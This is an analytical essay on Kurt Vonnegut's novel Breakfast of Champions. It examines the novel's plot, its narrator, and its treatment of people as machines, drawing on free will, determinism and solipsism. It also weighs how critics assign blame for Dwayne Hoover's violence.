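# Humans as machines in Kurt Vonnegut's Breakfast of Champions

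## What happens in Breakfast of Champions, and who tells it?

*Breakfast of Champions, or Goodbye Blue Monday* (1973) is the seventh of fourteen novels by the American writer Kurt Vonnegut (1922–2007). Vonnegut grew up in Indianapolis, survived the firebombing of Dresden as a prisoner of war, and became famous with *Slaughterhouse-Five* (1969), a novel based on that experience. *Breakfast of Champions* is a comic novel, written in very short passages and illustrated with Vonnegut's felt-tip drawings. It is about a car dealer who comes to believe that everyone except himself is a robot. The narrator half believes something similar about all human beings, including the car dealer.

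### The plot

Chapter 1 gives away the outcome. It introduces "two lonesome, skinny, fairly old white men" on a dying planet and reveals that one of them will go to an asylum, partly because of the other's writing.

The first man, Dwayne Hoover, sells Pontiacs in Midland City, Ohio. He is rich and charming. His wife killed herself by swallowing drain cleaner, and he barely knows his son Bunny, who plays the piano in the cocktail lounge of the new Holiday Inn. At night he talks to his dog. He gets worse as the book goes on. He sees a giant duck directing traffic and feels himself sinking into a rubbery dimple in the ground. He criticizes the clothes of his salesman Harry LeSabre, who secretly wears women's clothes and fears that Dwayne has found out. He accuses Francine Pefko, his secretary and mistress, of wanting him to buy her a Kentucky Fried Chicken franchise. He brushes off Wayne Hoobler,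 a Black parolee who has come to ask for work. Nobody steps in, and the narrator explains why in chapter 15. When a person in Midland City stopped behaving as expected, "everybody went on imagining that the person was living up to expectations anyway."

Kilgore Trout, the second man, lives in a basement in Cohoes, New York, with a parakeet, and installs storm windows for a living. He has written 117 novels and 2,000 short stories, all science fiction, which a pornographic publisher uses as filler to accompany its pictures. His one admirer, the millionaire Eliot Rosewater, gets him an invitation to the Midland City arts festival. Trout accepts because he thinks the festival ought to see an unhappy failure. In New York City he finds a question about the purpose of life on a lavatory wall. His answer is to be the eyes, ears and conscience of the Creator of the Universe, but he has nothing to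 write it with. A gang kidnaps and beats him. He hitches west with a truck driver, then with a traveling salesman in a Ford Galaxie.

In chapter 18 the narrator enters his own story. He sits in the Holiday Inn lounge wearing mirrored sunglasses, waiting to watch a confrontation between Dwayne and Trout, both of whom he says he created. He makes a telephone ring by deciding that it should, but he cannot make the bartender stop staring at him. He compares his limited control over his characters to "stale rubberbands".

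Rabo Karabekian, an abstract painter, is drinking there too. Midland City owns a painting of his that the locals resent, and he makes matters worse by sneering at the town's Olympic swimmer, whose father put her in the water at eight months old. He asks what kind of man would turn his daughter into an outboard motor. The waitress shouts at him. He defends his painting in a short speech, saying that awareness is the only living part of anyone and the rest is dead machinery. The drinkers are won over at once. The narrator, who until then had no respect for Karabekian's work, calls this the spiritual climax of the book and says that it has transformed him.

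Trout comes in only then, according to the online study guide LitCharts (*Chapter 21*). Dwayne has been hoping that some distinguished visitor will bring him a new truth about life. He gets hold of Trout's novel *Now It Can Be Told*, which tells its reader that he is the only creature with free will. Dwayne can read it on the spot because the narrator has just decided that he once took a speed-reading course. He believes every word and thinks the book is about him. He attacks his son, Pefko and others, and bites off part of Trout's finger. According to the New York Review of Books (May 31, 1973), eleven people are hurt. Dwayne goes to the asylum and ends up destitute.

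In the epilogue, the organizers have postponed the festival but forgotten to tell Trout, who sets out for it on foot. The narrator intercepts him and frees him, along with all the other characters from the narrator's career, comparing himself to Tolstoy freeing his serfs and Jefferson freeing his slaves. Trout will go on to win respect and a Nobel Prize for Medicine, but he wants to be young, and he is still shouting for that as the narrator leaves him.

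Karabekian gives his speech in the lounge before Dwayne attacks anyone, so he is not responding to the violence. The timeline in LitCharts' *Kurt Vonnegut Character Analysis* places the speech in chapter 19 and Dwayne's reading of Trout's novel in chapter 22. This order is easy to get wrong. The New York Review of Books goes straight from the speech to the freeing of the characters and describes Dwayne's violence afterwards. Carden (2016), in *Three Novels by Kurt Vonnegut (Deadeye Dick, Breakfast of Champions, and Bluebeard)*, at one point credits the speech with redeeming both the narrator and Trout, though Trout was still outside when Karabekian gave it. Elsewhere she traces Trout's change of heart to the violence, which fits the plot better. By his own account, the narrator has already changed when he writes the attacks.

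### From a world of robots to one man's delusion

Vonnegut had earlier tried to write a different novel under the same title. Richard Todd reported in "The Masks of Kurt Vonnegut Jr" (*The New York Times Magazine*, January 1971) that everyone in it but the narrator was a robot, and that Vonnegut abandoned it because he thought it was no good. The published novel is a different book, as Splice Today's *What's For Breakfast?* (2026) points out, but one of its characters comes to believe that everyone but him is a robot.

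In the draft, the robots were a fact of the invented world, and a reader would have had to accept them as one accepts a talking animal in a fable. In the 1973 novel, the same premise is the plot of a pulp paperback. A sick man mistakes the paperback for the truth and hits people, who end up in the hospital.

As in the draft, one person can choose and the others can't, but that person is now the book's author, and the others resist him a little. The narrator sits in the lounge among people whose moves he invents. Palmer's (1973) review for *The Spectator*, *Inside Vonnegut*, picks out the moment when Trout begins to suspect that his creator is sitting close by and does not know how to react, since his responses "were going to be anything I said they were."

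Vonnegut told David Standish in a July 1973 *Playboy* interview that *Slaughterhouse-Five* and *Breakfast of Champions* "used to be one book." He said the two would not mix, like oil and water, so he poured off *Slaughterhouse-Five* and kept what was left. Palmer gives a similar account and adds that Vonnegut rewrote the remainder repeatedly.

In the preface, Vonnegut calls the book a fiftieth-birthday present to himself and says he thinks he is trying "to clear my head of all the junk in there". The junk includes flags, underpants, the characters from his earlier books, and whatever else other people have put into his head, which he finds useless and ugly and which does not fit together. He would like his head to be as empty as it was at birth, and he promises no more "puppet shows". This aim explains much of what looks odd about the book, especially the drawings. He was gloomier when he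 told Standish that he could no longer live without a culture and had only a bunch of commercials in place of one. LitCharts' *Breakfast of Champions* interprets the junk as programming that an unjust society has installed. Vonnegut invites the comparison in the preface, where he admits he suspects that human beings are robots.

### Vonnegut, the narrator and the man in the sunglasses

The book's "I" is easier to understand if we distinguish three figures. Kurt Vonnegut was the man who lived in New York and wrote the book. The narrator is the voice that tells it. The narrator as a character is the person in the lounge, who drinks, worries about his sanity and, near the end, narrowly escapes a savage dog.

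The narrator has a great deal in common with Vonnegut. He has the same birthday and book titles, his mother killed herself with sleeping pills, and he sees a psychiatrist. Vonnegut told Standish that he was seeing a doctor every week about depression. Reviewers conflated Vonnegut with his characters from the start. Palmer wrote that Vonnegut, like Dwayne, had once been a Pontiac dealer, but Vonnegut had sold Saabs.

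But the voice is a performance. The narrator explains what a beaver is, and draws one, as if his readers had never seen the Earth, though Vonnegut was writing for Americans in 1973. The critic Tamas Benyei, whose article Carden summarizes, concludes that the narrator is talking to extraterrestrials, while The New York Review of Books describes him as addressing the children of a distant future. The narrator also knows the ending from chapter 1, yet the man in the sunglasses, sitting in the lounge, can be caught off guard by a painter he despises. In the preface the "I" takes a silly name, Philboyd Studge. The New York Review of Books treats this as a gag, or possibly as a precaution in case Vonnegut wants his freed characters back.

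The narrator says that people are machines, but it doesn't follow that Vonnegut thought so. His interviews offer limited help. Vonnegut told Standish that the book explains all its characters' motives by body chemistry, and he said of his own moods that he had been "responding to internal chemistry". But early in the same conversation with Standish, he had warned that everything he said was horseshit. Helen Pinsent objects to critics who approach the novel through its author's life, or through the tie between author and narrator, because she thinks they miss its larger themes. She has a point about the life, but the tie is harder to ignore in a book whose narrator claims to decide what everyone does.

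### Free will, determinism, the machine view and solipsism

The novel contains four distinct ideas, often mixed together. Suppose a woman on a crowded train gives up her seat to an old man.

*Free will* is the power to choose one's actions so that they are one's own and not merely the result of causes. If the woman has free will, standing up was her doing, and the old man is right to thank her.

*Determinism* is the claim that earlier causes fix every event, including human choices. On this view, her upbringing, how she slept, and everything else that had happened before the doors opened made it certain that she would stand. *Slaughterhouse-Five* contains a cheerful version of the idea, which The New York Review of Books quotes with distaste: "everybody has to do exactly what he does."

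The *machine view* holds that bodily parts, chemistry and instructions produce everything a person does, with no inner self freely choosing any of it. On this view, nerves, muscles, blood sugar and drilled manners made the woman stand up.

*Solipsism* is the belief that one's own mind is the only one. A solipsist across the aisle who saw one body rise and another sit down would think that neither felt anything.

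A person can hold some of these beliefs without the others. Determinism does not require people to be machines, since the woman might have an immaterial soul and earlier causes might still fix what it decides. The machine view does not require determinism either. If some of her chemistry runs on chance, nothing fixed her action in advance, but a random action is no more her own choice than a predictable one. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether free will can exist if determinism is true. Those called compatibilists say it can, because a choice may have causes and still express what the person wants and values.

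Solipsism differs most from the other views. The machine view applies to everyone, including whoever holds it, and leaves open whether the machines feel anything; the woman's legs may ache whatever caused her to stand on them. Dwayne applies the machine view to other people but exempts himself. He also assumes that creatures without free will cannot be hurt, which needs a separate argument. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought the novel finally raises the danger of sliding from the machine view into solipsism. If other people do behave like machines much of the time, how can anyone insist on their humanity? The reviewer found the question forced, but better than the book had seemed to promise.

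### Reception

Mixed verdicts like that one were typical in 1973. The same reviewer said science fiction had already overused the idea of people as machines, but still thought the book ended "in a mild blaze of wit". Palmer called the novel childish and philosophically muddled, then dazzling, and suggested that it might be to the second half of the century what *Ulysses* was to the first. Lawless wrote *Soggy Wheaties That Went Down Wrong*, in *The Harvard Crimson*, as a newly freed Kilgore Trout who calls the novel terrible. Random House's *Breakfast of Champions* page still quotes the word "Marvelous" from *The New York Times*.

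The novel still spent 56 weeks on the *New York Times* bestseller list, half of them in hardcover and half in paperback. Later critics have disagreed about it. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vonnegut, Kurt, Jr* puts it among the least impressive of the later novels. The Village Voice's *Vonnegut's Last Laugh* recommends it to any Martian who wants to know what sort of country America was, but concedes that its silliness lost Vonnegut the support of the tastemakers who had hailed *Slaughterhouse-Five*. In *Palm Sunday* (1981), Vonnegut graded his own books and gave *Breakfast of Champions* a C. He gave *Slaughterhouse-Five* an A and *Slapstick*, the novel that followed *Breakfast of Champions*, a D, as WNYC's *Kurt Vonnegut on Slapstick, His Sci-Fi Family Novel* recalls.

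## How does the narrator describe people as machines?

In the preface, the narrator traces his suspicion that human beings are robots to his boyhood in Indianapolis, where he watched a man with advanced syphilis trying to cross a street. The man shuddered in place "as though he had a small motor which was idling inside." The narrator explains that "carnivorous little corkscrews" had eaten holes in the man's brain. LitCharts notes that the narrator saw other such men in traveling circuses. The sight could easily make a boy think of engines, because the man wanted to cross but could not make his legs carry him, and an onlooker could notice the workings of a body that go unnoticed when someone walks normally.

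The narrator goes on to call all sorts of people machines, but he does not always mean the same thing by it. Sometimes he means that their bodies run on parts and chemicals, which is a claim about what causes behavior. Sometimes he means that they have been reduced to their jobs, as when he calls a secretary a typing machine, which is a claim about social role. And sometimes he is talking about slaves, and accusing the people who used them as machinery. These claims are independent of each other. A neurologist may think that the brain explains everything her secretary does and still treat him with courtesy, and a slaveholder may use people as machinery while being sure that they have immortal souls.

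### Test tubes and bad chemicals

The narrator also thinks of people as "huge, rubbery test tubes" with chemicals reacting inside them. He remembers neighbors with enormous goiters, swellings of the thyroid gland in the neck, who needed only a trace of iodine each day to lead ordinary lives. His mother wrecked her brain with sleeping pills. When he is depressed, he takes a pill and cheers up. So when he invents a character, he feels "a big temptation" to blame the character's nature on "faulty wiring", or on tiny amounts of chemicals the character ate or failed to eat that day.

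The narrator's explanations of goiters and syphilis are good because doctors know what is missing in people with goiters, know that a spiral bacterium causes syphilis, and can treat both. The narrator explains Dwayne Hoover's behavior just as confidently, but without any such knowledge. Josh Privett collects the main passages in an essay on The Daily Vonnegut. On page 46 of the 1999 Dial edition, "an unfortunate chemical reaction" causes Dwayne to insult an employee. Three pages later, his "bad chemicals" make him put the barrel of a loaded revolver in his mouth.

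The narrator doesn't name any of the chemicals. The only evidence for them is the behavior they are supposed to explain, and they would explain any other behavior equally well. If Dwayne had hugged the employee and put the revolver back in its drawer, the narrator could have attributed that to chemicals too.

The employee is Harry LeSabre, and the insult is about his clothes. Chemistry might explain why Dwayne is irritable that morning, but it doesn't explain why a remark about clothes terrifies Harry. Harry is afraid because he secretly wears women's clothes and could go to prison for it. Serrai, in *Landscapes of Destruction*, quotes the penalties from page 48: a fine of up to three thousand dollars and as much as five years at hard labor.

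Dwayne's wife has killed herself, and most readers will connect her death with the revolver in his mouth, though the sentence about chemicals does not mention her. Later, on page 170, the narrator describes Dwayne's visit to the Pontiac division's "destructive testing" area three months after her death. Engineers there abused cars until they broke, and Dwayne wondered whether God had put him on Earth to find out "how much a man could take without breaking." He compares himself to a machine because he is grieving, and a blood test would not reveal the question he was asking.

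Dwayne also has almost nobody to talk to. Serrai considers this isolation a crucial factor in his breakdown and points to the houses of Midland City, each screened from its neighbors. According to the extract from the novel on Random House's page, every house in Dwayne's part of town stands on at least four acres. His servant, Lottie Davis, goes home after supper, and although she and Dwayne like each other a lot, they hardly speak. He has a revolver because guns are easy to get. The narrator remarks that anybody who wanted one could buy it at the local hardware store.

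A defender of the chemical account could reply that grief and loneliness are chemistry too. That may be true, but then "chemicals made him do it" applies to everything anyone does, including Dwayne's charm and his kindness to his dog, so it no longer explains what went wrong.

Critics disagree about how seriously the narrator means his description of people as machines. Serrai thinks he dismisses chemical determinism by calling it a temptation. Privett thinks he confesses to the temptation in the preface and then gives in to it. Privett's reading fits the novel better, since the narrator is blaming Dwayne's chemicals by page 46. But the word "temptation" suggests that the narrator isn't sure the belief is true. He also says in chapter 1 that chemicals are only half of Dwayne's madness and that bad ideas supply the rest.

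### What Vonnegut told Playboy

In his July 1973 *Playboy* interview with Standish, Vonnegut sounded more sure about the role of body chemistry than his narrator does. He said nobody cares about the characters' childhoods or what happened to them yesterday, only about the state of their bloodstreams: "They're up when their blood streams are up". He had reached this view partly by taking Ritalin, a stimulant that a doctor prescribed when he was sleeping through whole afternoons. It puzzled him that something the size of a pinhead could make him feel so much better. He had supposed that he was depressed about Attica, the New York prison where the authorities had put down an uprising with gunfire in 1971, or about the American mining of Haiphong harbor in Vietnam, but he now decided that his own chemistry had been responsible. He had also noticed that he had lost his temper about every twenty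 days since he was six, whatever the people around him did.

Vonnegut's temper is fair evidence for an inner cause, since he lost it at regular intervals. His response to Ritalin is weaker evidence. It showed that chemistry could lift his mood, but this doesn't rule out Attica as a cause of his low mood, just as aspirin can relieve a headache caused by a blow.

Vonnegut also departed from the chemical account during the conversation, explaining his own unhappiness through childhood, ideas and unemployment, the things he claimed not to care about in his characters. His parents, he said, "wrecked their lives thinking the wrong things", and he had learned "a bone-deep sadness" from them. When Standish remarked toward the end that several characters in *Breakfast of Champions* consider suicide, Vonnegut agreed that suicide was at the heart of the book and started talking about the Great Depression.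 "The machines fired everybody," he said. As a child he had listened to thousands of people who could no longer follow their trades or feed their families, and who wanted to die of embarrassment. He called the novel his promise that he was now beyond suicide himself, and said that writing it had brought his anger at his parents to the surface.

The novel doesn't match the narrator's description of it. Dwayne's son Bunny once said that he would rather be a woman because men's behavior was "so often cruel and ugly." Dwayne responded by sending him to a military academy at the age of ten, and he stayed for eight years. The narrator plainly thinks this upbringing matters. He also combines chemical and social causes in a single sentence. LitCharts' *Chapter 8* reports that he blames the danger of Forty-second Street in New York on "chemicals and the uneven distribution of wealth."

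### Typing machines and child-bearing machines

The narrator calls Francine Pefko, Dwayne's secretary, "a machine made of meat—a typing machine, a filing machine". He describes her by the work the Pontiac agency needs from her, not by her body. If she quit, she would stop being a typing machine, though her body would be unchanged.

In chapter 15, every person in Midland City has "a clearly defined part to play". Some of the narrator's examples are jobs, such as Pontiac dealer and gynecologist, but they also include a female high school dropout and a black person. People in the town expect a Black person to act out being Black, much as they expect a gynecologist to do a job.

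People can also turn themselves into machines. Spirituality & Practice's *Breakfast of Champions or Goodbye Blue Monday* quotes the narrator's remark that women "trained themselves to be agreeing machines". Each woman had to do that training herself, and she could presumably have learned to do something other than agree. A machine in this sense is a person who has formed a habit for a reason.

The narrator calls Dwayne's birth mother "a defective child-bearing machine" who "destroyed herself automatically while giving birth to Dwayne." The description is cruel because it reduces her to one function and says she failed at it. LitCharts reads the line as Dwayne's own way of thinking about her, which protects him from the pain. That may be so, but the words are the narrator's, and he has his own reasons for wanting distance. "Destroyed herself" fits suicide better than death in childbirth, and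 the narrator's own mother killed herself. He describes her death in mechanical terms too, as something that chemicals did to her brain.

### People used as machinery

In Chapter 1, the narrator gives a short history of the United States, in which white "sea pirates" arrived in 1492 and began to rob and kill the people already living there. The pirates later set up a government, which teachers would describe to children as a beacon of freedom, and they "used human beings for machinery". They abolished slavery because it was so embarrassing, but they and their descendants still thought of "ordinary human beings as machines."

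Privett thinks these passages condemn a theory. In his view, American slavery depended on the idea that Black people are "machines made out of meat", and the secular picture of a human being as a body with no soul is partly responsible. The narrator does use the phrase more than once, but the history in chapter 1 suggests that the target is the practice of slavery. The pirates win because they have weapons and the best boats, and because nobody has ever met people so heartless and greedy. Philosophy plays no part in this account. When the narrator gets to the Civil War, he says that white Northerners felt cheated of "the most desirable spoils of that war, which were human slaves", which implies that they wanted slaves for their value.

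The narrator also says that Kilgore Trout's high school was named after Thomas Jefferson, a slave owner who was "one of the world's greatest theoreticians on the subject of human liberty". If a bad theory of human beings caused slavery, Jefferson's good one should have kept him from owning slaves.

In the preface, the narrator suspects that everybody is a machine, himself included. Slaveholders applied the idea only to other people, whom they chose by skin color: "Color was everything," the narrator says. It is doubtful that slaveholders fully believed even that much, since people do not fear revenge from machines. Vonnegut told Standish that white voters in 1972 were still afraid that the descendants of slaves might prove "so human that they wanted revenge".

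The theory still matters after slavery ends because it survives as a habit. Serrai points to an earth-moving machine in the novel whose nickname, built on a racial slur, equates it with a hundred Black laborers. The narrator says that Americans went on thinking this way about "ordinary human beings", not only about Black people. He describes Francine as made of meat, in nearly the same words he uses for slaves. Her case is far milder because she earns wages and can quit, but he looks at her in the way he says his country learned from owning people.

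Wayne Hoobler, the parolee who asks Dwayne for work, connects this history to the plot. He is twenty-six and has lived in orphanages, youth shelters and prisons since he was nine. In the jail at Shepherdstown, all the prisoners are Black and all the guards are white. In his cell he pasted up Dwayne's newspaper advertisements, with their motto "ASK ANYBODY—YOU CAN TRUST DWAYNE", and he came to believe that a job at the Pontiac agency would get him into a better world that he privately calls Fairyland. "Our names are so close," he says of himself and Dwayne. According to LitCharts, Wayne's forebears once owned the farm that later belonged to Dwayne's family.

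Dwayne and Wayne have similar names, and each reads a piece of commercial print as a promise to him personally. But the narrator explains Dwayne, who is rich and white, by chemicals, and Wayne by a list of institutions. LitCharts says that Wayne "doesn't exactly enjoy free will" and compares him with the robots in Trout's novel. That reading confuses two kinds of freedom, because a man in a cell may have as much power to choose as anyone else but fewer things to choose from.

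### Explaining the Earth to strangers

The narrator explains many things besides beavers for newcomers to the Earth. He defines charm as "a scheme for making strangers like and trust a person immediately" and describes a lamb as a young animal "legendary for sleeping well on the planet Earth." He says people urinate through a valve, and he gives the penis lengths of the men and the bust sizes of the women. Serrai counts 119 drawings in the novel.

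Vonnegut's own remarks suggest that the narrator is addressing children of the present, though critics have guessed at extraterrestrials or the children of the future. Vonnegut told Standish that he had once tried to write a manual for children called *Welcome to Earth*, which would tell them what kind of planet they were on and how to avoid poison ivy. He got stuck on explaining why people don't fall off the planet. "Gravity is just a word," he said. "It doesn't explain anything." The narrator's phrase "bad chemicals" could also be called a name that doesn't explain anything.

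In his review of the novel, Stevick (1974) assessed the narrator's voice using the passage on fried chicken, which begins with killing the bird and ends with a drawing of a bucket. He observed that a naive narrator has no sense of what is important, so he can include anything, and he can explain a body bag for dead soldiers in the same dull, helpful tone as the chicken. But the tone may tire readers or persuade them that Vonnegut is simple-minded. Unlike Gulliver, who explains England to a king, Vonnegut's narrator explains America to nobody in particular, and Stevick found the result bald. He thought the measurements and bathroom jokes were trivial. Donald Morse, whose article Carden summarizes, values the voice more highly because it makes readers notice things they have stopped seeing, such as a moving company named after the pyramids.

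The voice also suits the view of people as machines. Describing a thing to a stranger means saying what it is for, how big it is and how it works, and a person described that way sounds like an appliance. Will Kaufman, also in Carden's survey, thinks the childish manner lets Vonnegut condemn things while seeming only to report them. This works well for slavery, where the phrase "used human beings for machinery" states a fact flatly but conveys intense anger.

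Privett complains that describing the characters from the outside leaves them without inner lives. They don't develop and readers cannot feel for them, which he takes to be Vonnegut's point about the machine view. This fairly describes how the book treats Dwayne's mother, but it doesn't fit Harry or Bunny. The narrator follows Harry's dread closely and gives Bunny's full reason for wishing he were a woman. Privett's criticism fits Wayne least of all, since the narrator knows the secret name of the place where Wayne hopes to live happily ever after and draws it for the reader in capital letters.

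## Who or what is to blame for Dwayne Hoover's violence?

Kilgore Trout's *Now It Can Be Told* is a novel in the form of a letter from the Creator of the Universe to an experimental creature. Readers have posted its opening, which begins "Dear Sir, poor sir, brave sir," on Goodreads' *Breakfast of Champions Quotes*. The Creator explains that this creature is the only one in the universe with free will, and so the only one who "has to figure out what to do next - and why." The Creator says everyone else is a robot, including the "liking machines" and "hating machines" that seem to like or hate him. The Creator sympathizes with him for being "pooped and demoralized", since constantly having to reason in an unreasonable universe is exhausting.

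The robots exist for this one creature's benefit. In a later passage, which LitCharts quotes from chapter 23, the Creator says he programmed them to write books and songs for the creature, and to invent hundreds of religions so that the creature would have plenty to choose from. They have killed each other by the millions to amaze him. They commit cruelties and kindnesses "unfeelingly, automatically, inevitably", and only to provoke a response from him.

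Dwayne is especially susceptible to Kilgore Trout's novel *Now It Can Be Told* because he wants some truth that will let him laugh at his troubles, go on living and stay out of the local mental ward. He is exhausted, and the novel's narrator, the Creator of the Universe, tells him why. His wife killed herself, and if she was a machine, he no longer has to ask what he did wrong. LitCharts' *Dwayne Hoover Character Analysis* similarly argues that if other people are machines, Dwayne does not have to think about mental illness, suicide or his son's homosexuality.

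### How Dwayne gets from a paperback to a beating

Dwayne never sets out his reasoning, but it seems to go like this:

1. The Creator wrote this letter to me.
2. So everyone else is a robot.
3. Robots feel nothing.
4. So nothing I do to them matters.

Dwayne's reasoning goes wrong at the start, because Trout's "you" means whoever is reading the book, and two readers could not both be the only creature with free will. Even a letter written to Dwayne in particular could be false. The letter also undermines itself. The Creator says that robots write the books and that everything they do is meant to get a reaction, so Dwayne's only evidence that other people are robots comes from a robot.

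The claim that robots feel nothing is more harmful, because without it Dwayne would have no excuse for hurting anyone. He gets it from the Creator's word "unfeelingly." But a lack of free will doesn't imply a lack of feeling. Dwayne's dog probably has no free will, but it would still yelp if he kicked it, and Francine could also lack free will and still feel a broken jaw.

If other people really felt nothing, it would be hard to say why hitting them was any more wrong than hitting a typewriter. But Dwayne overlooks that if he is the only creature who chooses what to do, as the letter also says, he is the only one in the universe whom anybody could blame.

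Dwayne does not hold the machine view, because he exempts himself from it. Before the painter's speech changes his mind, the narrator believes that "we were all machines, doomed to collide and collide and collide", and that he is no more sacred than a Pontiac. That belief is bleak, but it applies to the narrator as much as to everyone else.

According to Josh Privett's essay on The Daily Vonnegut, Dwayne first smashes his son Bunny's head into the piano keyboard, then punches one woman on the jaw and another in the stomach because "he honestly believed they were all unfeeling machines". He breaks Francine's jaw and several of her ribs, and when Trout grabs him from behind to stop him, he bites off part of Trout's finger and spits it into Sugar Creek. Dwayne says he used to think that war, cancer, car accidents and the electric chair were a shame, but now he asks, "Why should I care what happens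 to machines?"

Dwayne should care what happens to machines if they can suffer. His behavior also suggests that he doesn't quite believe other people are machines. While he beats Francine, he shouts about the Kentucky Fried Chicken franchise he thinks she wants from him, and the narrator says his bad chemicals made him think she "richly deserved" the beating. Dwayne is angry with Francine as one is angry with a person, since a man may kick a vending machine that kept his money but doesn't usually think it deserved the kick.

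### Dwayne and his chemicals

The narrator offers two excuses for Dwayne. One is that bad chemicals drove him to hit people, so he could not help it. The other is that he believed people were unfeeling machines, so he did not know he was hurting anyone. His anger at Francine weakens the second excuse, and the first depends on chemicals that the narrator never identifies.

The order of events suggests that chemicals alone don't explain Dwayne's violence. Before he read Trout's novel, he had put a gun in his mouth, fired shots at home, crashed his car and insulted his employees, but he had not gone around beating people. According to the narrator, bad ideas gave his madness "shape and direction". As LitCharts notes, the narrator calls chemicals and bad ideas "the Yin and Yang of madness".

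But the bad idea does not explain everything either. Dwayne accused Francine of trying to get the franchise out of him, and told her that every woman was a whore, before he knew Trout's novel existed. He had been unhappy about Bunny for even longer. He already had these grievances when he read the book, and it gave him a reason to stop holding back.

David Myers, in *Kurt Vonnegut, Jr*, counts Dwayne among Vonnegut's "slaves to their own sick body chemistry". He describes Vonnegut's technique as "sadly to pardon the doer but to ridicule the inhumanity of his deed", and says Vonnegut pardons the doer because he believes people have no control over their chemistry. In 1969, the critic J. M. Crichton had complained of the earlier novels that Vonnegut was offensive because he would not take sides or assign blame. Myers replies that Vonnegut is quite definite about what is evil, but thinks everyone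 has some of it in them.

This is a good description of how the narrator treats Dwayne, whose misery is serious even though his ideas are ridiculous. It is harder to accept when Myers extends it to the Nazis. In a preview of *Breakfast of Champions* published in *Ramparts* magazine, Vonnegut wrote that "the Germans were full of bad chemicals." Taken literally, this would mean that millions of people in one country developed bad chemicals in the same few years, and it leaves out what they had been reading and hearing. Vonnegut may well have been joking, but the joke shows how much a person could excuse by blaming chemicals.

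Myers also says that there are no villains in Vonnegut's novels, but Don Breedlove, who has raped a seventeen-year-old waitress named Patty Keene, is hard to reconcile with that claim. During the rampage, Don comes out of the Holiday Inn's kitchen, where he has been repairing a gas oven. Dwayne shakes his hand and then hits him on the ear so hard that he never hears with it again. According to LitCharts, the narrator remarks that people in this book don't generally get what is coming to them, but that Don does. The narrator, not Dwayne, is punishing Don for the rape, and he shows no sign of thinking that Don's chemicals excuse him.

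The people of Midland City do not pardon Dwayne. After his stay in the asylum, his victims sue him for everything he has. He loses his house and moves to the Fairchild Hotel on Skid Row, where passersby marvel that he used to be "fabulously well-to-do". The lawsuits settle who pays for the injuries, not whether he could have avoided causing them. Some people who knew him are also "furious with themselves" for having ignored the signs that he was ill. Only Harry LeSabre noticed the signs, and he was afraid for himself.

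### Does Dwayne discredit determinism?

Robert Merrill blames Dwayne's belief in determinism. In a 1977 article that Carden summarizes, he borrows the term *wrang-wrang* from Vonnegut's *Cat's Cradle* (1963), where the prophet Bokonon uses it for a person who steers others away from a line of thought by reducing it to absurdity. Merrill thinks Dwayne does this to determinism by showing "the disastrous consequences of adopting a deterministic view of man."

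But a belief can have disastrous consequences and still be true, as when a correct diagnosis drives a patient to despair. To refute determinism by reductio ad absurdum, Merrill would have to derive something impossible from it, and a riot in a Holiday Inn is terrible but possible. He could make the weaker claim that determinism is dangerous to believe, whether or not it is true.

Dwayne is poor evidence for that claim too, because he isn't a determinist. He thinks that the Creator's program fixes what everyone else does and that he alone is free. A consistent determinist would have to see his own rage as an effect of earlier causes too, and it is hard to see how that would entitle him to anything. Privett's argument has the same weakness. He argues that Dwayne shows how a secular view of people as biological machines leads to abuse "if applied consistently". But Dwayne doesn't apply the view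 consistently, and he also believes that the machines cannot suffer, which isn't part of it.

Merrill has a better defense. Someone deciding whether to throw a punch has to choose without knowing what earlier causes have already settled. Perhaps, then, people who take up determinism tend to apply it to others and forget themselves, and Dwayne is an extreme example. The narrator is a counterexample to this psychological claim. He counts himself among the machines, as "a writing machine in good repair" when he writes well and one in bad repair when he doesn't. This belief has done him no good, but it hasn't made him violent.

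### Kilgore Trout's responsibility

Trout wrote *Now It Can Be Told* as fiction. The Soviet critic Maurice Mendelson, also in Carden's survey, thought that Trout believed people were machines, and that *Breakfast of Champions* shows this belief to be evil when Dwayne acts on it. The letter is weak evidence of what Trout believed. A novelist can invent a Creator without believing in him, and if this Creator were telling Dwayne the truth, Trout would be a robot.

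Tamas Benyei (2000), whose article Carden also summarizes, stresses that Dwayne misreads the book. He argues that Trout represents two kinds of science fiction writer, the pulp hack and the prophet, and that his fiction "leaks" into Dwayne's reality. Dwayne read the hack's book as the work of the prophet. The mistake was therefore Dwayne's, although he was looking for a revelation and losing his mind when he made it. Trout, who thought of himself as harmless and invisible, could hardly have foreseen such a reader.

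The narrator says in chapter 1 that Trout is nonetheless shocked to learn that "even he could bring evil into the world" through his ideas. Once Dwayne is in the asylum, Trout becomes a fanatic about ideas as causes and cures of disease. For a time nobody listens to him, a dirty old man crying out in the wilderness, "Ideas or the lack of them can cause disease!"

Kilgore Trout eventually devotes himself to mental health, and his epitaph is a line from his last book: "We are healthy only to the extent that our ideas are humane." The critic Jerome Klinkowitz paraphrases this as saying that people are healthy to the extent that their ideas are. Pinsent, in *Nothing Sacred, Nothing Gained*, objects that "healthy" and "humane" do not mean the same thing, because a humane idea also leaves room for other people and their ideas. The difference matters in Dwayne's case because Trout's novel brought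 him relief, and a doctor who asked only how he felt might have thought it was doing him good.

Josh Simpson (2004), again in Carden's summary, concludes that Trout learns "that as a writer he has a responsibility to the human community". Simpson compares Dwayne with two earlier characters who take Trout's stories to heart: Eliot Rosewater, who tries to build a loving utopia and breaks down, and Billy Pilgrim of *Slaughterhouse-Five*, who uses science fiction to reinvent a reality he can't bear. Eliot and Billy suffer the damage themselves, but Dwayne hurts other people, and Simpson thinks this finally makes Trout examine his work.

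Benyei and Simpson can both be right. Trout isn't at fault for what a stranger did after reading one of his paperbacks, but he now knows what can happen and has to take that into account when he writes the next one. Simpson goes too far, though, when he concludes that Vonnegut's novels ultimately warn against the dangerous ideas in science fiction. Trout says a lack of ideas can cause disease too, and he keeps writing.

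### The narrator and other storytellers

The narrator has less of an excuse than Trout. He gave Dwayne the bad chemicals, brought the two men together, invented a speed-reading course so that Dwayne could finish the book in time, and decided who would get hurt. Like the Creator in Trout's letter, who makes robots kill each other to get a reaction from one reader, the narrator breaks Francine's ribs for an audience. Dwayne is half right about his world, because the narrator has programmed everybody else in the lounge, but Dwayne doesn't realize that he has been programmed too.

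One could reply that Francine is fictional, and that inventing an assault on her is different from committing one. The narrator feels guilty anyway. Near the end he tells Trout, "I have broken your mind to pieces," and says that he wants to make it whole. He also accuses storytellers of harming real people.

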